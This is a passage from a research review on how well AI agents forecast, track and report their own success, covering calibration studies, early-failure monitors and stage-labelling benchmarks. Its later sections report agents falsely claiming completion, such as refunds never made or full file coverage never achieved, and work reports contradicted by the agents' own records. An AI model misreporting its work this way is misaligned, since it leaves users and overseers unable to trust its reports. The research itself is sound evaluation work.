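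One repair in the study was for Open Library, an online book catalog whose search results left out the identifiers that link books to Project Runeberg, a digital library. The agent added the identifier to the fields that the site fetches by default. The ordinary reviewer saw a small change consistent with the surrounding code and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer found that the function assembling each result didn't include the new field, so it would drop the identifier even if the search engine returned it. This reviewer estimated a 25% chance of success, and the repair failed.

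Over all 100 tasks, the average forecast fell from 73% to 61% for GPT, from 77% to 62% for Gemini and from 61% to 47% for Claude. The expected calibration error improved from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed runs that reviewers gave a forecast of 70% or more fell from 72% under the ordinary request to 45%.

When most runs fail, any change that lowers every forecast will improve calibration, even if the reviewer finds no real bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the forecasts fell for successful and failed repairs.

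| Model | Fall on successes | Fall on failures | p-value for the difference | AUROC, ordinary request | AUROC, bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT lowered all of its forecasts alike, which the rescaling that brought its ECE down to 0.01 does far better. But rescaling needs a record of past outcomes, while a change of wording can help before any outcomes have been recorded. Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell further on failures, as they would if the models were really finding bugs, but neither difference is statistically significant. Even if Claude's gain is real, it only returns its AUROC to the 0.64 it had before any work began.

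The bug-finding review also took nearly twice as many steps as the ordinary review (23.4 against 12.7) and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. Some of its benefit may come from the extra steps rather than the instruction to be critical. The study didn't test an ordinary reviewer that spent the same effort, so it can't rule this out.

The models also agreed less often under the new request. Before the run, all three were on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With bug-finding reviews after the run, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. Kaddour and colleagues see this as productive disagreement. Correct shared predictions rose from about 11 to about 17 per 100 tasks, but lower forecasts alone would produce some increase, because most of the runs failed.

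### Combining forecasts and changing the judge

Forecasts made before and after the run use different information, so combining them might help. Kaddour and colleagues tried using the average, the lower and the higher of the two. Using the lower forecast instead of the ordinary review cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude. They say the more cautious forecast is usually right when the two disagree. But with success rates of 22% to 35%, a cautious forecast would usually be right anyway. For GPT and Claude, the lower forecast was also no better than the ordinary review at separating successes from failures.

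Taking the higher forecast had the opposite effect. It was the most overconfident combination for every model, but it gave an AUROC of 0.68 for GPT, the best in the study, and 0.65 for Claude. This may be because the higher forecast is low only when both are low, and two separate low forecasts are stronger evidence of failure than one. For Gemini, the AUROC was 0.51, no better than chance. With only 100 tasks, the gap between GPT's 0.68 and the 0.62 from its forecast before the run could easily be noise.

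Models might also be overconfident after the run because they favor their own work. To check this, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini each judge both models' repairs on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own repairs an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both judges rated GPT's repairs about 20 points higher than Gemini's, and on the full set of tasks GPT's did succeed more often, by 13 points. Kaddour and colleagues call GPT's ratings self-preference and Gemini's the opposite, but a shared preference for GPT's repairs describes both results more simply. Changing the judge didn't remove the overconfidence in either direction, or help separate successful repairs from failed ones. When GPT judged Gemini's repairs, its AUROC was 0.39, although that figure means little with so few tasks.

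### Why Claude's confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

The Sonnet models in the first study grew more confident as they worked, but Claude Opus 4.5, in the second, seemed to lose confidence through most of the run. Neither team varied the likely causes one at a time, so any explanation of the difference is partly guesswork.

Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, in the same conversation that held its plans and earlier estimates. Kaddour and colleagues questioned a separate copy that only read the record. The working agent might be slower to doubt a plan it has been following. Results on finished work suggest that the choice of judge may not matter much, at least for telling successes from failures. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, compared a model's own confidence at the end of a task with the judgment from a second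 call to the same model, given the full record. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 for the four models' own estimates and from 0.74 to 0.83 for the second call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.79 both ways.

Those repairs came from a single call to the model, so there was no long run that could bias its judgment in favor of its own work. Zhang and colleagues also tested two multi-step benchmarks, one of simulated science experiments and one of everyday phone apps. The second call did better in five of the eight comparisons on these benchmarks and worse in three. None of these tests covered forecasts made mid-run, where the two Claude results conflict.

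The tasks and models also differed. Opus 4.5 solved only 27% of its SWE-bench Pro tasks, so a record of one of these runs, cut off three quarters of the way through, will often show an agent in trouble. SWE-bench Verified is easier for current models, so an agent working on it more often reaches a state that looks finished. The Sonnet models went up to version 4.5, and Opus 4.5 is a separate, larger model that may behave differently.

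The timing of the forecasts could account for much of the conflict. The copies of Opus 4.5 were about as confident after the run (61%) as before it (64%), and less confident only in between, while the repair was incomplete. The curves for the Sonnet models include more finished runs as the step count rises, because Barkan and colleagues carried the last estimates forward. If Claude models are confident whenever a repair looks complete, the Sonnet curves would rise as more runs finished, while the Opus curve would fall until the repair appeared. This is an inference, but the experimenters could check it by plotting the Sonnet forecasts against the share of each run completed.

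Results from the household tasks of Yang and colleagues may help explain why the Sonnet models gained confidence even on tasks they failed. When a model believed that its last action had made progress and kept the same forecast, its confidence in that forecast usually rose, whether or not the belief was correct, but it rose less when the belief was wrong. If coding agents respond the same way, their confidence would rise faster on runs that are going well than on runs that aren't, which is what Barkan and colleagues saw.

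### Newer models and other kinds of work

The models in both coding studies date from 2025 or earlier. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) reports that more recent models still have trouble judging finished repairs. The study collected 900 runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 on the harder problems in SWE-bench Verified, of which 73% succeeded. Two other models read each run and stated the probability that it had succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol had an AUROC of 0.57 and Qwen-3.8 27B had 0.66. Their Brier scores were 0.23 and 0.22, both worse than the score of about 0.20 that always answering 73% would have earned.

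The judges were not the models that did the work, so this tests how well a model can review another model's work rather than forecast its own success. Leaving out the easier problems also makes it harder to tell successes from failures, which may be one reason the scores are lower than those of Zhang and colleagues. On a set of office workflows with a success rate of 39%, GPT-5.6 Sol told successes from failures no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), and its ECE was 0.58. If its errors were all on the optimistic side, its average forecast was about 97% on the workflows and about 93% on the coding tasks, even though the success rate was almost twice as high on the coding tasks.

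Forecasts improved during the work in the simulated homes of Yang and colleagues. Before starting, the eight models tested, which include GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, predicted that they would meet nearly all of a task's requirements. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, and by the end all eight were more accurate, though still too optimistic on the whole. The ECE fell for every model, including a drop from 26% to 9% for Claude Haiku 5.5, while the AUROC rose for five models and fell for three. For both scores, a forecast is correct only if it names exactly the requirements that were met, so they don't measure forecasts of plain success.

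The models changed their previous forecast in only one report in eight, but when they did, accuracy rose by 36 to 59 percentage points, depending on the model. Of the unchanged forecasts, 91% predicted complete success.

Part of the improvement comes from the setting. At the end of a household task, the agent only has to describe a room it has been watching, and it can often see whether the bread is eaten or the lights are off, whereas a coding agent can't see the tests that will decide whether its repair succeeds. This difference probably explains some of the contrast with the coding studies. It may also matter in deep research, where agents search many web pages for an answer. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that in deep research, confidence at the end of a run is far more informative than confidence earlier on.

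## How early can an agent recognise that a run is failing?

When an agent researches a question on the web, its stated confidence gives little warning of failure until the run is nearly over. Li, Yu and colleagues found this in *Last Step Matters* by asking agents how confident they were at every step and checking when their confidence began to differ between successful and failed runs. Coding agents give somewhat earlier signals, but these are weak, and some may reflect only how hard the task is.

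### Confidence during a long search

Li and colleagues gave each agent a Google search tool and a reader that summarized the relevant parts of a web page. They used 200 questions from BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find online; 289 from its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh; and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Five open-weight models (Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6) attempted every question eight times. On BrowseComp, the average run took 32 steps and 32% of runs succeeded.

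The AUROC of stated confidence, averaged over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, was at most 0.60 halfway through a run and still below 0.70 at 90%. It jumped to 0.85 at the end. Kimi K2.6 gave the best early signal, but its AUROC was only 0.67 halfway through.

Measures based on the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words did no better than stated confidence alone, and neither did statistical models that combined five signals. Using the lowest stated confidence so far, instead of the latest, raised the halfway AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62.

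The agents were also far too optimistic. Their average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% by the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

The wording of the question may explain some of the early weakness. With each tool call, the agent rated how likely that call was to turn up useful information, but a run can fail even when a search is useful. Li and colleagues therefore tried two other wordings with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and saw the same late jump. But both were about whether continuing on the current path would lead to the right answer, not whether the run would succeed, so an agent that expected to succeed by switching paths should have given a low figure.

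### Measuring progress in hindsight

To compare runs of different lengths, Li and colleagues marked 11 evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of the steps, in each finished run of at least 11 steps. At each point they used only the agent's statements up to then. But like Kaddour and colleagues' checkpoints, these points depend on the run's final length, which is unavailable to a live monitor. Step 10, for example, is halfway through a 20-step run but only an eighth of the way through an 80-step run.

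The length of a run can by itself predict failure on some tasks. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, replaced GPT-5.1's confidence figures with one divided by the number of steps. This score had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99 in simulated household tasks, but was no better than chance on copies of real websites.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, measured how much this kind of hindsight can add. They rebuilt a published failure predictor for coding agents. Its AUROC was 0.63 when they tested it a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 when they tested it after a fixed number of turns, with a similar amount of the run visible. Predicting from the run's final length alone gave 0.61.

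A live monitor of research agents would therefore probably do worse than the 0.60 that Li and colleagues report. But it could do better if confidence tends to rise with the step count and long runs tend to fail, because comparing runs at their halfway points would then inflate the confidence of failing runs relative to successful ones. The 0.85 at the end doesn't have this problem, because the harness can detect when the agent has given its answer.

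### Changing direction

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal largely to path switching, in which an agent gives up one line of search and starts another. In one BrowseComp run, the agent had to name someone who was headmaster of a school between the 1940s and 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

| Step | What the agent did | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
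| 1 | Searched for a headmaster who became an ambassador in the 1970s | 70% |
| 2 | Reworded the same search | 65% |
| 3 | Switched to searching for a headmaster whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switched again, combining the laureate, the headmaster and the ambassador | 55% |
| 5 | Opened the Wikipedia page on Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Searched for a Nobel laureate among former students of Mfantsipim School | 90% |
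| 7 | Confirmed that the answer was Bartels | 95% |

The first two figures are for searches that the agent soon dropped, so they are weak evidence of how the run would end. Confidence was lowest for the search that produced the right lead. A harness that stopped runs whenever confidence fell below 60% would have ended this run just before the agent opened the right page.

Li and colleagues counted switches by searching the agents' text for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs (an average of 8.5 per run), 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs (4.7) and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam (1.3). A manual check of 200 runs showed that the method almost never reported a false switch but missed about a quarter of the real ones.

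They then lined up the runs at their last detected switch. In the five steps before it, the rank correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5.

Hard questions might cause both frequent switching and uninformative confidence, so Li and colleagues divided GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions into three groups by how many of the eight attempts succeeded. Between one step before the last switch and five steps after it, the AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 for hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 for medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 for easy ones. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain the rise. The figures before the switch also suggest that early confidence barely predicts whether a run will succeed among questions of similar difficulty.

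Path switching is only a partial explanation. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has gathered more evidence whether or not it changed direction. Comparing them with steps at the same distance from the end in runs that never switched could separate the two effects. Early confidence was also weak on Humanity's Last Exam, where the method found no switch in most runs. A live monitor couldn't just wait for the last switch, because another might always follow.

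### Interrupting a run or starting again

A harness can predict failure by flagging any run whose confidence figure is below a threshold. Li and colleagues tested thresholds of 80% and 90%, halfway through a run and at its end. Precision is the share of flagged runs that failed, and recall is the share of failed runs that were flagged. The last two columns convert their averages into approximate counts for 100 runs, of which 62 fail and 38 succeed.

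| When | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 38 | 18 |
| Halfway | 90% | 0.64 | 0.96 | 60 | 33 |
| End | 80% | 0.95 | 0.46 | 29 | 2 |
| End | 90% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 47 | 6 |

The 80% rule would interrupt nearly half of the runs that would otherwise succeed if it were applied halfway through. The 90% rule, applied at the end, catches three quarters of the failures and wrongly flags about one in six successes.

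Li and colleagues then compared two published ways of acting on low confidence. In the first, called AUQ, the agent pauses when its confidence drops below 80%, reflects and makes a new plan within the same run. The second, *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025), lets the agent finish and restarts the task if the final confidence is below 90%, telling the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. It allows up to ten attempts. The comparison counted every step, including those spent on reflection and repeated attempts.

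With similar numbers of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy than interrupting for both models on all three benchmarks. Accuracy rose as the limit on attempts increased. In their own tests, Ou and colleagues found that restarting raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp from 33.8% to 54.5%, using an average of 3.9 attempts per question. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts gave 47.5%. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved less, from 29.5% to 41.8%, using an average of 5.7 attempts.

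The comparison favors restarting over reflection, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The methods also use different thresholds, and reflection revises the plan while restarting begins a new attempt. A restart halfway through might also have beaten reflection. Restarting at the end also can't recover the resources used by the failed run, and avoiding that waste is the main reason for wanting an early warning.

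### Why a researched answer is easier to judge than a patch

A final AUROC of 0.85 is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found when fresh copies of a model reviewed finished code patches. The use of coding tasks can't fully explain this gap, because Li and colleagues also tested three of their models on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found final AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87.

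It also doesn't seem to matter much whether the agent or another copy of the model gives the estimate, as Zhang and colleagues' tests suggested. *Last Step Matters* used one of its alternative wordings in a separate call to the same model, and the AUROC also rose sharply at the end. If anything, asking the agent itself should encourage overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied it. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they came from the user and as high as 60% when they came from the model. The information available to the judge may matter more, since the model in the separate call could see the record of the run and Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers couldn't.

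The best-supported explanation is that the agent can check an answer it has researched. A BrowseComp question lists several facts about its target, so an agent that has found Bartels can look up the school and the laureate. An agent on a command line can likewise run a program and read the output, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read the code. The scores in *Last Step Matters* fit this explanation. The final AUROC averages 0.89 on BrowseComp and 0.85 on BrowseComp-zh, but only 0.79 on Humanity's Last Exam, where many answers depend on expert reasoning that no web page can confirm.

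Some failed searches are also easy to recognize because the agent has found nothing. Ou and colleagues, whose agent setup Li and colleagues followed, told their agents never to say they couldn't find an answer. An agent that finds nothing then has to guess, and it can report low confidence in the guess. In their tests, answers with a stated confidence below 70% were almost never right. By contrast, a coding agent that has misunderstood the task still produces a patch that looks complete.

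Final confidence is not this informative for every research agent. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight sets of factual questions. The AUROC of its final confidence averaged 0.58, and 0.55 after training that rewarded only correct answers. The model also stated its confidence after each search. Experiments on its internal activity suggested that the last figure it gave before answering strongly influenced its final one, making the final figure partly a repetition of an earlier judgment.

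Larger and newer models can have the same problem. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, answered financial questions from a folder that mixed the relevant documents with many others. They answered 68% to 81% correctly, and Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The test had only 41 questions, and its automatic grading affected some of the paper's conclusions, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that the BrowseComp result holds for the newest models on other kinds of research.

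### What search and code do to confidence

The kind of tool an agent uses may affect its confidence too. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared web search with code execution. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without tools, with tools, and after training to use the tools. To keep the comparison fair, they measured average confidence only on questions the model got wrong in all three conditions.

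| Tool | Question set | No tool | With tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Search | HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Code | AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Code | AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Code | MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search raised confidence in wrong answers, and running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often stops with an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the agent may treat a page that shares words with the question as support for its answer.

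The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject. The model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, where its confidence started much higher. Even after training, the agent using code was about as confident in its wrong answers as the model had been in wrong factual answers without a tool. Without training, access to code also lowered the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12% to 4%, so its lower confidence may partly reflect difficulty using the tool.

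Running code also didn't clearly help the agent tell right answers from wrong ones. Once trained to use the tools, the agent had an AUROC of 0.49 on AIME 2024 and 0.62 on MATH-500, compared with 0.60 on both sets of factual questions. The results therefore don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, whose search agents ranked their finished answers well despite being badly overconfident. Xuan and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so the effect of tool type on larger models is unknown.

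### Earlier signals in coding runs

On Terminal-Bench, confidence was informative sooner. Halfway through, the AUROC was 0.72 for GLM-4.7, 0.78 for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 0.66 for Qwen3.5-27B. Li and colleagues suggest that it is harder to abandon an approach and start again because commands change files. In line with this, they found switches in only half of the terminal runs, with an average of 2.1 per run. However, these figures use the same hindsight measure of progress.

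*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by checking coding runs at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on. The judge saw only the step count and the three latest steps. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.64 when judging their own runs, even though the runs compared had cost similar amounts so far. Claude Opus 5 did better on Sonnet's runs, with 0.75 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro.

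Stopping runs on signals of this strength doesn't reliably lower the cost per solved task. On SWE-bench Verified, stopping GPT-5.6 Luna's runs on Luna's own judgment ended 14% of the runs that would have failed and 9% of those that would have succeeded, and it raised the cost per solved task by 8%. On SWE-bench Pro, where Sonnet's runs were more expensive, stopping on Sonnet's own judgment cut the cost per solved task by 29%, but it ended 17% of the runs that would have succeeded. Lin and colleagues also found that models recognise hopeless runs late, but stopping when the model predicted it could not finish within its budget still saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs.

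Some methods that don't rely on the agent's own reports seem to give much earlier warnings. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) predicts failure from a model's internal activity after the first exchange with its environment. In TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, stopping the runs predicted to fail cut the tokens generated by 60%, with a target of keeping 90% of the successful runs. But a prediction made that early may mostly identify hard tasks. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested similar predictors on successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same coding task, the AUROC averaged about 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

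Other early predictors did little better on that comparison, scoring about 0.50 to 0.55. For a group of older Llama models, the AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, so evidence about a run builds up as it proceeds. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) uses such later evidence to stop and retry coding runs that look likely to fail. It saved 15% to 20% of tokens with a target of stopping no more than about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that it raises no alarm in the first 20 steps.

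Stronger agents may give less warning before they fail. Across 17 models on one set of tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures were harder to predict in more capable models. The AUROC within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest model, but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest, which is no better than chance.

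## Can an agent say how far it has got and whether it has finished?

Agents often misjudge both how far they have got and whether they have finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang et al.) found that older models usually named the wrong stage once they had started a task. Several newer models did well mid-task but often described a finished task as unfinished. In other kinds of work, agents frequently claim to have finished when they haven't.

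### Who decides when a run stops

Wang and colleagues examined 17 widely used agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building harnesses, and found that 13 use the model's output to decide whether to continue. Some check its text for a set phrase. Others stop when the model replies without calling a tool, or when it calls a tool for submitting a final answer. OpenHands, a harness for coding agents, marks a run as finished when the model sends a message without a tool call, even though the software has a separate status for agents that are stuck.

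One telecom support task required a data speed of at least 200 Mbps. The agent, a GPT model, called the function that signals completion when the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps, and the harness stopped the run. There was no simulated customer to object. In this setup, GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 30. These failures don't necessarily mean that the agent wrongly believed it had succeeded.

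### Four stages of a support call

Wang and colleagues ran their main test on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a second model plays the customer. The agent ended each message by choosing one of four labels: NEEDS_INFO (still gathering information), READY (about to make the first change), POST_OBS (something changed but work remained) and COMPLETED.

The researchers took the true stage from the state of the replayed environment and counted a task as complete once that state passed the benchmark's checks. In 20 tasks that had to end with a transfer to a human, the agent also had to have made the transfer. The researchers couldn't tell from the state whether an agent still needed information, so they accepted either NEEDS_INFO or READY until the state changed.

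The table gives the share of correct reports at each stage. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, it ignores a formatting error discussed below.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 12% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 74% | 64% |

Claude Opus 5 resembled the newer models here, with 95% correct in mid-task and 64% after completion.

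Most of the mid-task errors would not have stopped a run early. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels were for a stage the task had already passed, usually the one in which nothing had changed yet. The other 10% to 18% were false reports of completion. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were wrong about nine times in ten, so somewhere between 8% and 17% of all their mid-task reports were false reports of completion, which is enough to make it dangerous to stop a run based on the label.

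The wording of the labels may explain some of the errors. An agent that has fixed one fault and is about to fix another could easily call itself "ready". In line with this, the three worst models got every mid-task label wrong in 62% to 85% of runs on picture-messaging tasks with several faults, but in only 28% to 52% on tasks about restoring phone service.

When the newer models don't report a completed task as complete, the reason looks more like caution than confusion. Of GPT-6 Astra's 135 reports on completed tasks, 18 came after a transfer to a human and 42 came before the customer had said anything like "it works now". It used COMPLETED in none of those 60 reports, but in 65 of the other 75. On telecom tasks the customer can check the phone, so waiting for confirmation is sensible, even though the benchmark counts it as an error. Wang and colleagues identified confirmations only by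 keyword search, and they don't claim that caution is the cause.

### A wrong format or a wrong judgment?

GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a format for structured data. The original scoring software looked for the label at the end of the message, so it marked all the model's reports wrong, at every stage. The table shows the scores for the same replies with the wrapper removed. A harness that reads labels strictly would also have received nothing usable from this model. A few lines of code would fix that, but no change to the software can correct a label that names the wrong stage. GPT-5.6 Sol wrapped about a third of its replies and also often named the wrong stage, so removing the wrapper raised its mid-task score only from 29% to 42%.

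Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks left the label out at least 90% of the time, so their scores are almost no evidence of whether they could judge their progress.

To separate these failures, Wang and colleagues built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios in scheduling and customer support. The model receives a fixed conversation and writes only the next turn, so earlier mistakes can't affect the result. In one example, the user wants a meeting moved and the participants notified. The meeting has been moved, and the agent now has to tell the user so and add the label for unfinished work. It can fail in four ways:

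- It writes a useful message but leaves out the label.
- It writes the label in a broken format.
- It sends the notifications instead of reporting.
- It reports in the correct format but names the wrong stage, such as COMPLETED.

Six of the seven models in the main StageIF comparison were significantly worse at reporting their stage before the task was finished than afterwards, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reported correctly 98% of the time at the end, but only 1% of the time when it was ready to act and 3% after the first action. About 14% of responses gave the wrong stage after the first action, compared with less than 2% at the other points. In most failures, the model left out the label or made a tool call instead of reporting.

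StageIF therefore mainly measures whether a model stops to report, so a low score is weak evidence that the model has misjudged its progress. An agent that goes straight on to notify the participants is arguably doing what the user wanted. Opus 5 also gave correct reports on 99% of the finished StageIF tasks, so it doesn't always hesitate as it did in the support calls.

### Attempts to correct the reports

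Telling the model the true stage did little to reduce the StageIF failures, which suggests that most of them did not come from misjudged progress. For the six models with a clear gap, it closed at most a sixth of the gap, even at the most favorable end of the confidence interval. A reminder placed just before the reply reduced missing labels from 25% to 17% at the two points where the agent could act, but about half of all responses were still tool calls instead of reports. Turning on reasoning changed mid-task scores by −12.5 to +7.5 points, while the gaps were 52 points or more.

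Asking about the stage separately seemed to work better. When Wang and colleagues took replies that lacked a label and asked the model only to classify the stage, it was right in 98% of 2,654 cases. However, the true stage was NEEDS_INFO in every case, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. When the model had wrongly claimed completion, it repeated the claim in all 820 answers to the same question.

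Changes to an agent's environment could also lead it to report falsely that it had finished. When Wang and colleagues removed the tool needed for the last step and added a note that another system would handle that step, false reports of completion rose from 6% to 64%, though the task was no further along. Some models may have taken COMPLETED to mean that they had nothing left to do.

Alternatively, the harness can check the state of the task. In a further experiment, agents finished 41% of tasks when a missing label ended the run, and 54% when any message without a tool call handed control back to the user. They finished 81% when the harness tracked the true state and sent a message telling the agent to continue. That message also let the agent use default values for missing details, as the user's messages did in the other conditions. Without this permission the figure fell to 41%, so checking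 the state helped only when the agent also had a way to fill in missing details. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which the agent submits evidence of completion and a fixed program compares it with the record of tool results before the run can end. Both methods require someone to define completion for each task in advance.

### Claiming success too early

A false claim of success is more harmful than a wrong label mid-task, because the user may never check the work again. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final state of the database in 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight models. In the airline and retail tasks, 45% to 48% of failed runs ended with a false claim of success, such as a refund that the agent never made. Because most runs succeeded, false claims made up only about 6% of all runs. The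 share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked but did not check that it had.

In telecom the share was only 3%. Advani suggests that agents may make fewer false claims there because the customer can check the phone, but cautions that this is a single domain with 15 cases. The run that stopped at 27.5 Mbps fits this explanation, since it was a telecom task with no customer to check the result.

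Some false claims are about facts the agent could have looked up in its own history. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and say how much they had covered. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Agents still missed at least one file in 68% of the 1,140 runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed full coverage in its final report or didn't mention the gap.

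| Model (100 runs each) | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed full coverage falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Reviews that falsely claimed full coverage missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as reviews that covered every file. The agents could have reported their coverage accurately by comparing the file list with their own tool calls, whereas a coding agent has to predict whether its code will pass hidden tests.

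The problem also appears in everyday programming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, 69% overstated success. That set consists of errors that users noticed, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of the errors that nobody catches.

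An agent's admission of failure seems more trustworthy than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build and improve other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the record, and all nine were claims of completion. None of the 21 admissions of failure or partial completion conflicted with it. This pattern may not hold in conversations, because the newer models often reported finished support tasks as unfinished.

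### Working on after the solution

Coding agents also tend to keep working after they have solved the task. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct fix by step 9, and a median of 54% of the steps in its successful runs came afterwards. The median for GPT-6 Luna was 36%. Across the models whose extra steps they classified, 48% to 63% of those steps were checks, such as running tests, and 15% to 29% were spent exploring the code. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one.

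Much of this extra work is reasonable, because the agent can't see the hidden tests. Among GPT-6 Luna's runs that produced a correct fix at some point, 80% had one after the first edit and 96% had one at the end. Submitting after the first edit would have prevented later edits from breaking correct fixes, but it would have lost more solutions than it saved. The extra steps therefore show how much work an agent could save if it knew the hidden test results, and they shouldn't all be counted as waste.

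Agents sometimes keep working even when they have evidence that they can't finish the task. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, added faults to solvable repair tasks, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. Where only outside help could remove the fault, agents gathered enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, but 34% of runs continued until all 80 steps were used. Giving agents a tool for requesting human help cut that share to 7%, which suggests that many had continued at least partly because they lacked an acceptable way to stop. Their requests nearly always identified the fault, but 36% only partly described what the agent had done and tested.

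### Grading the finished work

Some work can be partly finished. In ProgramBench, the agent receives a compiled program with its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The agent's score is the share of tests the new program passes. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an August 2026 post that also covers estimates of running time, had agents grade their own results from 0 to 100 without seeing the tests.

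Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20% on average, and the grades they gave themselves had little relation to how well they did on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its work by 7 points, and gave itself grades in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 underrated its work by 11 to 15 points. It gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

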